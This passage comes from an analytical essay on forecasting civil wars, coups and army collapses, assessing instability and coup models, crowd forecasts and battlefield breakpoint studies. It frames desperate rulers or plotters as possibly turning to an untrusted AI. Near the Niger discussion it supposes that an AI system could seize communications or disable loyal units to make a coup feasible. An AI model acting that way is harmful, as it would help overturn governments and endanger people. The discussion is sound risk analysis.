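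Even 26% is too high for the top tenth of all countries. The samples had an unusually large share of countries on the verge of instability, so their top tenth was a smaller, higher-risk group. The 11% from the 1995–2004 test is a much better guide to the risk that a score in the top tenth implies.

### Does factionalism predict violence or describe it?

The model's strongest warning sign, factional competition, may already include some of what it is supposed to predict. Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, pointed out that Polity defines factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent". Under the same definition, extreme factionalism may take the form of rival governments or civil war.

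Goldstone and colleagues answered by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. The effect of factionalism barely changed, though it should have shrunk if factionalism were only another name for unrest. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how good the added measures were, because the people who coded a country as factional may have noticed violence that those measures missed.

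The Center for Systemic Peace later rechecked the coding, using more detailed records. *Research and Development* reports that the Center revised the histories of 74 countries, changed about 20% of the data points, and became more confident in the finding about factionalism. This check was not independent, because the Center produces the Polity data and its head, Monty Marshall, helped build the model. The number of changes also shows how much these scores depend on judgement.

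Vreeland's objection matters less for forecasting civil wars than for explaining them. If coders record factionalism before a war begins, it can be a useful warning even if it partly reflects violence already under way. But officials would probably already know about that violence, so they would learn less from the warning than the odds ratio of 37 suggests.

### Accuracy after the original test

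Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, applied the 2010 model to other periods and found that its accuracy varied a great deal. The model was most accurate in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and did relatively poorly in more recent years.

One possible explanation is the Arab Uprisings of 2011, which struck autocracies that the model would have rated as fairly safe. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that this wasn't the only reason. They found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and they argue that the causes of instability change over time. If they are right, even a well-designed model can fail, because the next decade may differ from the ones it was built on.

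Statistical forecasts of conflict can be badly wrong. *We are finally getting better at predicting organized conflict* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) describes a Peace Research Institute Oslo study that forecast conflict from 2010 to 2050. The study put the chance of violence in Syria below 0.05%, but civil war began there in March 2011.

Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, tried to build a simpler and more durable model than the 2010 one. The 2010 model could no longer be run as published because nobody had updated the data on state-led discrimination since 2009. Their model used only regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last episode of instability. In their data for 1976–2017, instability began in 109 of 5,421 country-years, or 2.0%.

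They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a model's average precision as its cut-off falls and it catches more onsets. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores the base rate, about 0.02 here. Their one-year model scored 0.108 on years between 1975 and 1999, and 0.078 on 2000–2015, which they had held out for testing. It did several times better than guessing, but most of its warnings would have been false. Their two-year model scored slightly higher on the later period, at 0.084, but a two-year window contains about twice as many onsets, which makes a higher score easier to get.

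Baillie and colleagues found the later scores reassuring because these fell within the range they expected from the earlier period. For the one-year model, that range was 0.04 to 0.18, which is so wide that accuracy could have fallen substantially without the score leaving it. The result therefore does little to answer Bowlsby and colleagues.

Two of the model's forecasts show what a successful warning can look like. For the Central African Republic in 2002, the model estimated a 30% chance of instability within two years, mainly because the country was a factional democracy. For Ivory Coast in 2000, it estimated 10%, mainly because of high infant mortality. Both countries became unstable within two years. A foreign ministry that acted only on probabilities above 50% would have ignored both warnings.

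Baillie and colleagues' model also rates countries as riskier the longer they have been stable, which seems to contradict Mueller and Rauh's finding that a new outbreak is most likely just after an old one. Baillie and colleagues suggest that countries emerging from instability are too exhausted to fight again. The counting rules may also be part of the reason, because the Task Force treats a second outbreak within five years as a continuation of the first. A country that has just become stable can therefore hardly ever be recorded as having a new onset.

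### The Task Force's data and its successors

The Task Force's public work has largely stopped. George Mason University housed the data and analysis until Jack Goldstone left in 2012, according to the university's page on the *Political Instability Task Force*. The Center for Systemic Peace says that its US government funding, which came through the Task Force, ended in February 2020. By then, a Task Force consultant had developed an algorithm to produce Polity scores automatically. The Center put updates on hold, and the public versions of the instability list and the Polity scores end in 2018. Since the government could produce its own scores, it may have continued the work in private.

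Much of the public effort has moved to forecasting monthly deaths from conflict. A leading example is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which researchers at Uppsala University built, initially to cover Africa. Håvard Hegre now leads it at the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted it, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026).

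An average forecast does not show how likely the worst outcomes are. For example, a model might forecast an average of 50 deaths next month in each of two countries. In one, a low-level insurgency is nearly certain to kill about 50 people. In the other, there is a 99% chance that nobody will die and a 1% chance of a war that kills 5,000. A government preparing for a catastrophe should care far more about the second country.

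For this reason, the VIEWS team invited researchers to forecast probability distributions, which give the chance of each possible number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) explains that such forecasts can reveal a low but alarming risk of a very large war. Entrants first produced trial forecasts for 2018–2023, then forecast July 2024 to June 2025 before the events happened, which is a much stricter test than the one Goldstone and colleagues ran.

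*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes one entry. It divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator. Its models first estimate whether conflict will kill anyone in a square in a given month, and then how many people, producing a separate probability distribution of deaths for each square. In the average month, fewer than 0.4% of squares had any recorded conflict deaths.

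Their forecasts beat simple benchmarks based on past violence on nearly every measure, up to a year ahead. The margins were tiny, but a simulation suggested that this was mostly because nearly all the squares are peaceful, so even a much better model can improve the overall score only slightly. The gains came from places with violence. When they compared rankings country by country, the simple benchmarks did better in countries without violence.

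The newest models still depend heavily on data about past violence, and Mittermaier and colleagues acknowledge that timing remains a weak point. They suggest that some of the apparent randomness in conflict may reflect missing data, such as data on what the main actors want. Knowing what a leader wants is probably the most important missing information for predicting a desperate choice.

Other systems make forecasts about particular governments. The Economist asked RAND, an American think tank, to try its new AI forecasting system on Iran, and the system estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs or outputs. Whatever happens in Iran, one forecast can't show whether the system is reliable. Testing that would take many forecasts of 20%, about a fifth of which should come true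 if the system is reliable.

### Governments and factions outside the models

The 2010 model forecasts the start of an episode of instability, so it can't warn about a government already fighting a civil war. Goldstone and colleagues, like Baillie and colleagues, excluded every country where an episode was continuing. The Task Force lists long-running episodes in Russia, India and Israel that were still going on in 2003, so the 1995–2004 test made no forecasts for these three countries, all of which have nuclear weapons. Syria would have been excluded once its war began, and the model could have given no warning as Assad's position collapsed.

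VIEWS covers wars in progress, but it forecasts the number of deaths rather than which side will lose. A month with 2,000 deaths may mean that a government is about to fall or that it is crushing its enemies. Deaths may drop just before a defeat if soldiers stop fighting and go home.

The 2010 model gives full autocracies, including China and North Korea, relatively low odds of instability. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because a regime near the bottom of the Polity scale can't fall another six points. But partial autocracies also had about seven times the odds of civil war that full autocracies did, so the definitions don't fully explain it. Still, the Task Force lists three episodes of instability in China, beginning in 1956, 1966 and 1988.

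A low estimate for China would cover only the likelihood of a crisis, not what its leaders would do in one. The model may be more useful for regimes between democracy and full autocracy. Its partial autocracies resemble the semi-repressive regimes whose leaders, in Goemans's account, have the most to fear from a moderate defeat. If the two categories overlap, the countries most likely to become unstable include many whose leaders would be tempted to gamble. Nobody has tested this with the Task Force's data.

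The model is even harder to apply to the United States. In 2016 the Center for Systemic Peace began to code American politics as factional, which it says put the country at high risk under the 2010 model. But Baillie and colleagues note that their data contained no rich factional democracies, so any estimate for one is an extrapolation from much poorer countries. The Center also records an adverse regime change in the United States in 2025, but this isn't good evidence for the model because the Center coded both the warning sign and the event.

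These models don't treat factions as separate actors. A country-year model gives a president, a general plotting against him and a rebel movement the same score, even though an event that helps one may be disastrous for another. An intelligence service that fears a purge, or a rebel movement about to lose its last town, might have more reason than the government to turn to an untrusted AI.

Even for governments, the 2010 model has no variable describing the leader. Goldstone and colleagues tested the leader's years in office and dropped it, and they list no measure of what would happen to the leader after losing power. Models that forecast coups and other forced removals month by month are more relevant, because they at least try to predict what will happen to the leader.

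## Forecasts of coups and forced changes of leader

Goemans found that most leaders who fall to a coup or a revolt then suffer exile, jail or death. A good forecast of coups would therefore be a closer measure of a leader's personal danger than a forecast of civil war. But coups are rare and plotters hide their plans, so forecasters have few cases to learn from and little to observe beforehand.

### The records behind the forecasts

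Many coup forecasters start from a list of coups kept by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the sitting executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters, or people acting for them, hold power for at least seven days. The list excludes plots discovered before anyone acts and rebellions by people outside the state.

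The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a broader list, with 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Including conspiracies gives a forecaster about a third more events to learn from. But a government can invent a conspiracy as an excuse to arrest its opponents, so some of the listed conspiracies may not have been real.

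Forecasters also need data on the people in power. One Earth Future, a US non-profit, published the REIGN dataset (Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance), which describes each national leader and the electoral calendar month by month. By April 2019 it held more than 130,000 leader-months. Yearly data are much cruder. If a president loses office in June, a dataset that records whoever is in office on 31 December describes only the successor for that year.

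Curtis Bell, who created REIGN, also developed the best-known monthly coup forecast, CoupCast. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, it estimated how likely each leader in the world was to be overthrown by a coup in a given month. Its developers searched academic research for likely causes of coups and used machine learning to turn data on those causes into probabilities.

CoupCast last published estimates in August 2021, so it made no public forecasts for the coups in Burkina Faso in 2022 or in Niger and Gabon in 2023. One Earth Future handed the project to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Jonathan Powell, co-author of the coup list, now directs it from the University of Kentucky. The team planned to relaunch CoupCast in spring 2025, but in January 2026 its web page still listed the relaunch as upcoming, and no new forecasts seem to have appeared.

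### Separating the countries at risk from the rest

Beger and colleagues forecast irregular leadership changes, a broader category than coups. They counted 45 between March 2001 and March 2014, of which about 35% were classic military coups and 38% followed mass protests. Most of the others were armed revolts. The list includes the resignation of Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, during protests against austerity in 2012. He became a city mayor a few months later, so a leader who is forced out doesn't always face ruin.

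Their method, split-population duration regression, adapts a model that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Some patients recover for good, while others can relapse at any time. Similarly, the method assumes that some countries are practically immune to coups and revolts during the period in question. It multiplies the chance that a country is at risk by the chance that an at-risk country would have such an event that month.

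Suppose a country has a 50% chance of being at risk, and a country at risk has a 1% chance of a forced change each month. The country's monthly chance is then 0.5%. A country at risk has only about a 30% chance of going ten years without a forced change (0.99 multiplied by itself 120 times), while an immune country is certain to. If ten years pass without one, the chance that this country is at risk falls to 0.15 / (0.5 + 0.15), or 23%, and its monthly chance falls to 0.23%. In the real model, other variables also affect both the chance that a country is at risk and the monthly chance for a country at risk.

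A model without this division would spread the risk across all countries, overestimating it in Sweden and underestimating it in Mali. But nobody can observe immunity directly, so Beger and colleagues followed the usual convention of labeling a quiet period "at risk" only if it eventually ended in a forced change. Under that rule, an analyst with data up to 2010 would have had to label Hosni Mubarak's Egypt as immune, a few months before protesters brought him down.

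Because protests, coups and rebellions have different causes, the researchers built seven models on different themes, including inflation, protest and unrest in neighbouring countries. They combined these using a technique from weather forecasting that gives more weight to models that have been accurate and that differ from the others. The model of unrest spreading from neighbours received 68% of the weight, a model of internal conflict received 29%, and the other five received less than 1% each.

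One of those five described the leader: how long he had been in power, whether he had seized it, and whether a foreign power had installed him. None of these traits had an effect distinguishable from chance, so the forecasts contained almost no information about the person whose desperation matters here. Leaders may still be important, since 45 events are very few for testing such effects.

The combined model had an AUC of 0.839 on held-out test data from May 2012 to March 2014. Only eight country-months in these data had an event, so one or two more unpredicted events could have changed the AUC noticeably. When the researchers merged the same monthly forecasts into yearly ones, the AUC rose to 0.959, because the model no longer had to identify the right month. They estimated that the model caught about a quarter of events, and that about half its warnings were followed by an event within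 six months.

### Live forecasts for Thailand and Yemen

Beger and colleagues delivered their forecast for April to September 2014 on 8 May. Two weeks later, the Thai army seized power. In Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the researchers' blog, they reported that Thailand had been fourth on their list of 168 countries. (A revised version of the forecast puts it fifth.)

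A reader pointed out that the model's 9% forecast for Thailand meant a 91% chance of no forced change. Beger replied that 9% was 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month probability with a monthly rate. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so the model's forecast was about nine times the average. The forecast was useful but not astonishing, given that Thailand had already had more than a dozen coups and coup attempts, and six months of mass protests.

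The top 20 probabilities in the revised forecast add up to about 1.2, which implies a forced change of leader in roughly one of those 20 countries and none in the other 19 or so. A coup in one of them therefore fits the forecast well.

The next year's forecasts missed Yemen. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) explains that the team published a list of seven countries for January to June 2015, which it expected to account for half of all forced changes of leader. It expected another 25 countries to raise that share to three-quarters. Yemen's president, Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi, resigned in January and fled to Saudi Arabia in March, but Yemen had ranked 33rd, one place too low for even the longer list.

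Yemen had been third in the 2014 forecast. The team found that it ranked high only if they used the 2014 models, left out data from the 1990s, and kept some suspicious estimates of how much of Yemen's population was excluded from power. The 2014 forecast therefore seemed better partly because of data that the researchers didn't trust.

Protests in August 2014 pushed Yemen up to ninth in the monthly rankings. After Houthi rebels took the capital in September, Yemen fell back to around 30th, even though Hadi's position was getting worse. The model responded to reports of protest and fighting, which can become less frequent once the rebels have won.

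The team shortened the delay in releasing its forecasts. In *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, Ward and Beger (2017) report that they issued new six-month forecasts every month during 2015, between five days and two weeks into each forecast period. They describe the models' accuracy on new data as high. They were more cautious on their blog, where they reported an AUC in the high 0.8s but said they had barely begun to improve precision.

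### The 2017 coup forecasts and Turkey

The gap between AUC and precision is clearest in the yearly forecasts for 161 countries that Ward and Beger (2017) presented to a general audience in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* They forecast successful and failed coups separately, then combined the probabilities. For Turkey, they estimated a 4% chance of a successful coup and a 6% chance of a failed one. The chance of avoiding both is 0.96 × 0.94, or about 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of some attempt. Burundi had the highest estimated risk, at 12%.

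Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* describes the two methods the forecasters used, lasso regression and a random forest. Lasso regression starts with many variables and drops those that add little. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forecasters built the models on data from 1960 to 2006 and tested them on data from 2007 to 2016.

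| Event | Method | AUC | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coup | Lasso | 0.766 | 0.020 |
| Successful coup | Random forest | 0.725 | 0.037 |
| Successful coup | Average of the two | 0.732 | 0.038 |
| Failed attempt | Lasso | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| Failed attempt | Random forest | 0.785 | 0.023 |
| Failed attempt | Average of the two | 0.836 | 0.030 |
| Any attempt | Both averages combined | 0.806 | 0.052 |

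Despite an AUC of 0.806, the model had a precision-recall score of 0.052, so very roughly only one warning in 20 would have been right. Guessing would have scored around 0.02, because there were two to four attempts a year in the test period. The model was better than guessing, but an official who received one of its warnings should still have expected no coup.

The two measures can also rank models differently. For successful coups, lasso had the higher AUC, but its precision-recall score was about half the random forest's. An official who can investigate only a handful of countries should prefer the random forest.

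Ward and Beger later worked out what their models would have forecast for 2016 using only earlier data. Turkey ranked 26th for any coup attempt and 11th for a failed one. In July 2016, part of its army tried to seize power and failed. The models had not rated Turkey a high risk for 2015, so its rise in the rankings was a modest warning.

But the attempt in Turkey was the only one in 2016. An official working down the list would have had to watch 26 countries to include Turkey, and the other 25 would have been false alarms. The list for failed attempts would have cut the number of countries to watch to ten, but nobody could have known that the next attempt would fail.

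Better data might improve these forecasts. The forecasters left out the size and budget of the armed forces and the number of rival security services because too many figures were missing. They also lost about 30% of coup attempts since 1960 to missing data, many of them in newly independent states. The students at the LSE found that the army's influence in government was the strongest predictor in their own models, more than six times as important as the next one.

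They also suggest comparing a country's risk with its own past. Haiti's estimated risk in 2024 was fairly low, at about 0.3 out of 1, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above the country's average. They report that a coup followed within weeks. This is a sensible way to look for sudden deterioration, but a rise of that size isn't rare. If risk followed a bell curve, about 6% of countries would be that far above their own average in a given year by chance, or about nine of the 150 in their study.

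Neither set of models is much use for rich democracies. Ward and Beger put the risk of a coup attempt in the United States in 2017 at 2%, which ranked it 103rd. This risk was higher than for almost any other developed democracy, largely because of US infant mortality. The LSE students' models did not predict the storming of the US Capitol in 2021 or of Brazil's government buildings in 2023. If a country with an advanced AI industry had a constitutional crisis, analysts would have to rely on other evidence.

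### Crowds and AI forecasters

Human forecasters can use evidence that isn't in any dataset, such as a rumour that a general has stopped attending cabinet meetings. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, analysed 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 volunteers made on 303 questions for the Good Judgment Project, a US-funded forecasting tournament in the 2010s. He averaged recent forecasts, giving more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often. Averages of many forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so he then moved them further away, changing 80% to 89%, for example. The resulting forecasts had an AUC of 0.985.

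That figure is far above the coup models' 0.8 or so, but the two aren't comparable because the tournament covered many kinds of events, some much easier to predict than a coup. Some forecasts were also made only a day before the question closed, when the answer may have been obvious.

Crowds have a much shorter track record on coups. In February 2025, 22 people on Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025) put the chance of a successful coup in either region before May at 25%, and none happened. Their forecast was reasonable given how often coups had recently occurred. The background to a similar question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2025), lists nine successful coups in Africa since 2020. At that rate, the chance of at least one in Africa would have been about 33% over the same three months and about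 58% over six.

Forecasting a coup *somewhere* in Africa is therefore fairly easy with a list of recent coups, but naming the country is much harder. Crowd forecasts also cover only the countries that someone asks about. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* gave Haiti a 69% chance and Mali 68%. Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau, Benin and Niger were not among the top 30 countries on its list, although Niger had had a coup only 18 months earlier. A statistical model is less likely to leave out a country, as long as data on that country exist.

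AI forecasters could combine the two approaches by reading the news for every country every day. RAND's system, with its 20% estimate for Iran, is an early example, but such systems are hard to test on coups. At two to four attempts a year, a live test would take about a decade to collect 30 events. Testing on past coups is faster, but a language model may have read about those coups during training and could be remembering the answer. Success at forecasting elections or share prices would be weak evidence that an AI system can forecast coups.

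### The coups and attempts of 2025–26

Three coup attempts in late 2025 offer a rough check on the forecasts. In October, soldiers in Madagascar sided with protesters and took power. In November, officers in Guinea-Bissau seized power days after a presidential election, before the results were announced. In December, soldiers in Benin tried to overthrow the government and failed. The attempted mutiny in Niger came in August 2026.

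CoupCast was not running, and none of the other models described here seems to have produced a public forecast for these months. The table compares the four countries' records in Beger and colleagues' data with the odds on a small play-money market, *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025*.

| Country | Forced changes of leader, March 2001 to March 2014 | Market on 2 August 2025 | Market on 29 October 2025 |
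|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | 2 | Not in the top 20 | 95% (after the coup) |
| Guinea-Bissau | 4 | Not in the top 20 | Not in the top 20 |
| Benin | 0 | Not in the top 20 | Not in the top 20 |
| Niger | 1 | 14% | 11% |

In August 2025, traders in the market *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025* thought Syria the most likely, at 34%. By late October, the market reflected the upheaval in Madagascar, but its 20 likeliest countries still didn't include Guinea-Bissau, where soldiers acted four weeks later, or Benin, where they acted six weeks later. The traders may have been few and careless, or nobody may have thought to add these countries. A simple count of past upheavals would have drawn attention to Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar but missed Benin. The odds for Niger covered only 2025, so they are of little use for judging the risk there in August 2026.

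Soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace, the state broadcaster and an airbase beside the capital's airport on 29 August, according to PRS Group's *Niger Coup Attempt & ICRG Risk Metrics* (2026). PRS sells political risk ratings and presents the attack as a test of them, but an account written afterwards can't show what a client would have learned from the ratings in July. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reports that state media put the number of disaffected soldiers in the hundreds. The army retook the base the next day, according to Reuters' *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026), reportedly with Russian help.

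The mutiny in Niger may not have been a coup attempt. Niger's defence ministry described a breach of discipline by soldiers who tried to detain their comrades and fired on strategic sites. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) concluded three days later that the public evidence did not yet establish an organised plan to take power. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, whether it was a coup attempt depends on the soldiers' aim. If a model had flagged Niger, its warning could count as a hit or a false alarm, depending on what the coders believe the mutineers wanted.

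### Coup risk and desperation

Even the highest coup forecasts would give a ruler little reason to despair or to gamble on an AI he didn't trust. Ward and Beger estimated a 4% chance of a successful coup in Turkey in 2017. If a successful coup carried the 80% chance of exile, jail or death that Goemans found, President Erdoğan's risk of any of these through a coup that year was about 3%.

Rulers judge their risk of a coup by what they hear about their own country, not by public models, which estimate how often coups happen in similar countries. A ruler whose security chief has just uncovered a plot may think he has an even chance of losing power within the month, while a forecaster still puts that chance at 3%. A ruler may also be unaware of a real plot because his officers are hiding it.

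A ruler in danger may also have better options than an untrusted AI. When soldiers tried to overthrow Benin's government, Nigeria bombed rebel positions and the West African bloc ECOWAS announced that it would deploy its standby force, according to BISI's *Benin's Failed Coup Attempt*. A president whose neighbour will send aircraft within hours has much less need to turn to an untrusted AI.

Some coups may not threaten the ruler at all. Some people suspect that President Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau arranged his own overthrow to prevent the publication of election results, though nobody has proved this. If he did, the event would still appear on a coup list as soldiers removing a president, and a forecaster who had flagged the country would claim a success, even though the generals would have been helping the president avoid an election defeat.

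The plotters may be more desperate than the ruler. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, model a coup as a coordination problem in which each person joins only if he expects enough others to join. If P is the chance of success, b the benefit of a successful coup and k the loss from joining a failed one, joining is worth Pb − (1 − P)k and staying home is worth nothing. When b and k are equal, a plotter needs a better than even chance of success.

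Their model treats staying at home as safe, but it isn't safe for an officer who expects to be arrested in the next purge. If b and k are both 1 and doing nothing gives him a payoff of −0.6, he does better by joining whenever P is above 0.2. A purge can therefore provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. Ordinary soldiers can face a similar choice. Profile's *В Нигере подавили мятеж военнослужащих на авиабазе в Ниамее* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that the mutineers in Niger came from areas where units were suffering heavy losses against the local branch of Islamic State. The article doesn't establish their motive, but men who expect to die at the front have less to lose by rebelling.

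Baker and colleagues also separate how much people want a coup from how feasible it is. In their model, a coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least as large as the regime's strength. Officers who badly want to act but can't recruit enough soldiers will usually give up. If an AI system could seize communications or disable loyal units, they would need fewer recruits, and a coup that had been impossible might become tempting. A forecasting model trained on past coups would not predict this, because every plotter in its data needed people.

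Plotters would need help most once their attempt had begun to fail. On the morning of 29 August, according to Reuters' sources, the mutineers in Niamey had the state television on their side, but government forces still held the palace. By the next day the mutineers had lost the airbase. That left about 24 hours to warn that they might try something more reckless, and CoupCast, even at its best, updated only once a month.

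## Battlefield data: can the collapse of an army be seen coming?

Analysts usually get months of data on losses, retreats and captured ground during a war, whereas a mutiny can be over in a day. Armies have long tried to use such data to work out how much damage a force can take before it gives up. The simplest answer is a breakpoint, a supposed level of losses at which a military unit stops fighting.

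### Losses and defeat

War games need a rule for ending simulated battles, and a breakpoint is a convenient one. The Dupuy Institute's *C-WAM 4 (Breakpoints)* (2018) describes a US Army game in which a ground unit below 50% strength can only defend, and players remove it below 30%.

Helmbold (1971), in *Decision in Battle*, tested a more flexible version for RAND. In his model, each side's breakpoint is drawn at random before the battle from a range that is the same for all battles, so one force might give up after 8% casualties and another after 30%. He also assumed that the two sides' losses rise together in a fixed relation, so the share of its men one side has lost determines the other side's share.

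Under the breakpoint hypothesis, attackers' and defenders' losses should be related in the same way whoever goes on to win. For example, if defenders have lost 20% of their men by the time attackers have lost 10% in battles that attackers win, the same should be true in battles that defenders win. Helmbold checked this using 1,080 battles from a reference work covering 1618 to 1905 and found that losers generally suffered about twice the casualty rate of winners, whether they were attacking or defending. So a 20% loss for defenders went with a 10% loss for attackers when attackers won, but the figures were reversed when defenders won. No single relation can produce both results, and Helmbold called the hypothesis "untenable".

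In the 933 battles where either side could have retreated in good order, losers lost 15.8% of their men on average and winners 7.7%, but this difference doesn't by itself show that losses predict defeat. Losses varied widely, and the side with the heavier losses lost less than 5% of its men in 13% of these battles and a third or more in 10%. Some of the losers' casualties may also have come after they broke, because routs sometimes turned into massacres, which would make their heavier losses partly a result of defeat.

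Helmbold also describes attempts to work out who had won a battle from both sides' final losses. William Schmieman's formula was right 79% of the time, and 97% of the time when he first sorted the losses into the winner's and the loser's, but nobody can do that during a battle. Helmbold's own attempt to repair the breakpoint model also fitted the data better when the relation between the two sides' losses depended on who won, but then it couldn't be used to predict the winner.

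His test rejects the model's assumptions as a group, so a particular battalion might still have a breakpoint that depends on its training, leaders and mission. But an analyst would have to know that breakpoint in advance, and breakpoints seem to vary widely. In 1954 Dorothy Clark studied 43 engagements in which infantry battalions broke. Helmbold reprints her figures for 30 cases in which an attacking battalion had to stop and reorganise or switch to defence. The battalion's casualties on that day and the two days before ranged from 3% to 33%, with a median of about 14%. Clark concluded that casualties were probably not the main reason units broke.

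Robert McQuie, an analyst at the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency, looked for the reasons in more recent wars. The Dupuy Institute's *Battle Outcomes* (2017) summarises his 1987 article, which drew on 80 engagements between 1941 and 1982. For 52 of them he gave the reason why a force abandoned its attack or defence:

| Reason | Share of engagements |
|---|---|
| The enemy enveloped, encircled or penetrated the force | 33% |
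| A neighbouring friendly unit withdrew | 13% |
| The force had no reserves left | 12% |
| Losses of men or equipment | 10% |
| The enemy achieved surprise | 8% |
| The enemy occupied key terrain | 6% |
| Truce or surrender | 6% |
| The enemy brought up reinforcements | 4% |
| Heavy bombardment, supply shortage, weather or orders to withdraw | 2% each |

Losses were the reason forces quit in only about five of the 52 engagements. McQuie found that most forces quit after losing less than 10% of their men in the battle, while many war games ended battles only when casualties reached 15% to 30% a day.

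Giving one reason per engagement is somewhat artificial. A commander who retreats because the enemy is about to surround him is trying to avoid casualties, even if he has suffered few so far. But that supports McQuie's main point, because the commander is reacting to losses he expects, which don't appear in a count of the dead. The evidence is also thin. The Dupuy Institute's *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine* (2018) calls the end of battles one of the least studied aspects of combat and identifies only two studies of breakpoints since 1954.

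### Why one retreat leads to another

The second most common reason in McQuie's table was that a neighbouring unit had withdrawn. An individual soldier's best choice similarly depends on what he expects his comrades to do. If he fights on after they have run, he will probably die for nothing, but if he runs while they hold, he may face a court martial. In the same way, a plotter in Baker and colleagues' model joins a coup only if he expects enough others to join.

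Suppose a company has 100 soldiers. Ten will leave whatever the others do. Another 20 will leave once they know that 11 have gone, 30 more once 25 have gone, and the last 40 once 50 have gone. After the first ten leave, everyone else stays, because the next group won't leave until an eleventh soldier has gone. The company could hold like this for weeks.

Then one of the last 40, who are among the company's most reliable soldiers, hears that the enemy has taken his village, and he goes home. His departure brings the total to 11, so 20 more leave, which makes 31. That is more than 25, so another 30 leave, which makes 61. That is more than 50, so the remaining 39 leave too.

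If the group of 20 had been waiting for 15 departures instead of 11, he would have left alone and 89 soldiers would have stayed. An analyst counting soldiers the day before would have found 90 in either case. The outcome depends on how many departures each soldier is waiting for, and soldiers have good reason to hide that from their officers, let alone from a foreign intelligence agency.

News can also change many soldiers' minds at once. If an ally promises air support, most of them may be willing to stay even after more of their comrades have left. If the ally then withdraws its aircraft, a single departure could be enough to make a company collapse, even if it was stable a day earlier and has lost no one since.

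Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) tested whether surrender spreads in this way from one battle to the next. They collected data on 597 battles in 82 wars between states from 1939 to 2011. A battle could involve several armies, so they recorded each pairing of an army with an opponent separately, for a total of 1,720 records. For each, they compared the number of soldiers who surrendered with the number who had surrendered earlier in the same war, giving more weight to recent or nearby battles.

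They measured the effect in standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly a battle's typical distance from the average). When recent surrenders from the same army were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in the current battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher on a logarithmic scale. The figure was 0.24 for recent surrenders by other armies fighting the same enemy. When they gave more weight to nearby battles instead of recent ones, the figures were 0.23 and 0.19. None of these results is likely to be due to chance. But the effects are moderate, and most of the variation between battles must have other causes.

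Surrenders could also cluster without any soldier copying another. An army short of food and ammunition may lose thousands of prisoners in March and thousands more in April because of the same shortages, and a very strong enemy may take many prisoners from every army it fights. Lehmann and Zhukov's fuller models therefore included the balance of forces, which side was attacking, and lasting differences between armies and between wars. They also point out that some popular explanations rely on factors that change too slowly to account for the timing. Nazi ideology, for example, had not changed when German soldiers began to surrender en masse in 1945.

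A recent surrender is a useful warning for a forecaster, whether soldiers are copying each other or suffering from the same shortages. The published version of the study, *Until the Bitter End* (2018), adds that mass surrender is unlikely without a recent precedent. That is reassuring about an army that has held so far, but it means the method can't predict the first mass surrender of a war. The data also cover only wars between states, whereas two of the most sudden recent collapses, in Afghanistan and Syria, happened in civil wars.

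### The will to fight

RAND returned to the subject in 2018 with two reports on the will to fight, which its researchers define as the disposition and decision to fight, act or persevere. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) covers military units and recommends that the US Army adopt a single definition and model of the will to fight, and include will to fight in war games and in every overall estimate of ground forces' performance. *National Will to Fight* (McNerney, Connable and colleagues, 2018) covers governments and proposes 15 variables that might explain why some keep fighting and others stop.

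In *The Will to Fight and the Fate of Nations*, Connable and McNerney (2018) complain that the American military calls will the most important factor in war but doesn't act accordingly. The National Intelligence University (2024) makes a similar criticism of American intelligence. It says the United States knew a great deal about the armies and leaders of the Middle East before the Arab Spring, but struggled to see events as people in the region saw them.

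RAND's model of national will is exploratory, and analysts can tailor it to each conflict. That makes it useful as a checklist for someone who might otherwise look only at tanks and aircraft. But two analysts could weight the same 15 variables differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same government. To test whether the model can forecast anything, researchers would have to fix the weights in advance and apply them to many wars, including wars in which no side collapsed.

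After the Afghan army collapsed, General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that the United States could count trucks, guns and units, but "we can't measure a human heart from a machine" (quoted in Atran (2022)). He was right, but that doesn't fully excuse the forecasters, because soldiers' willingness to fight depends partly on things that people can count, such as whether their wages have arrived and whether anyone can repair the helicopters that bring them food.

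### Signs that outsiders can observe

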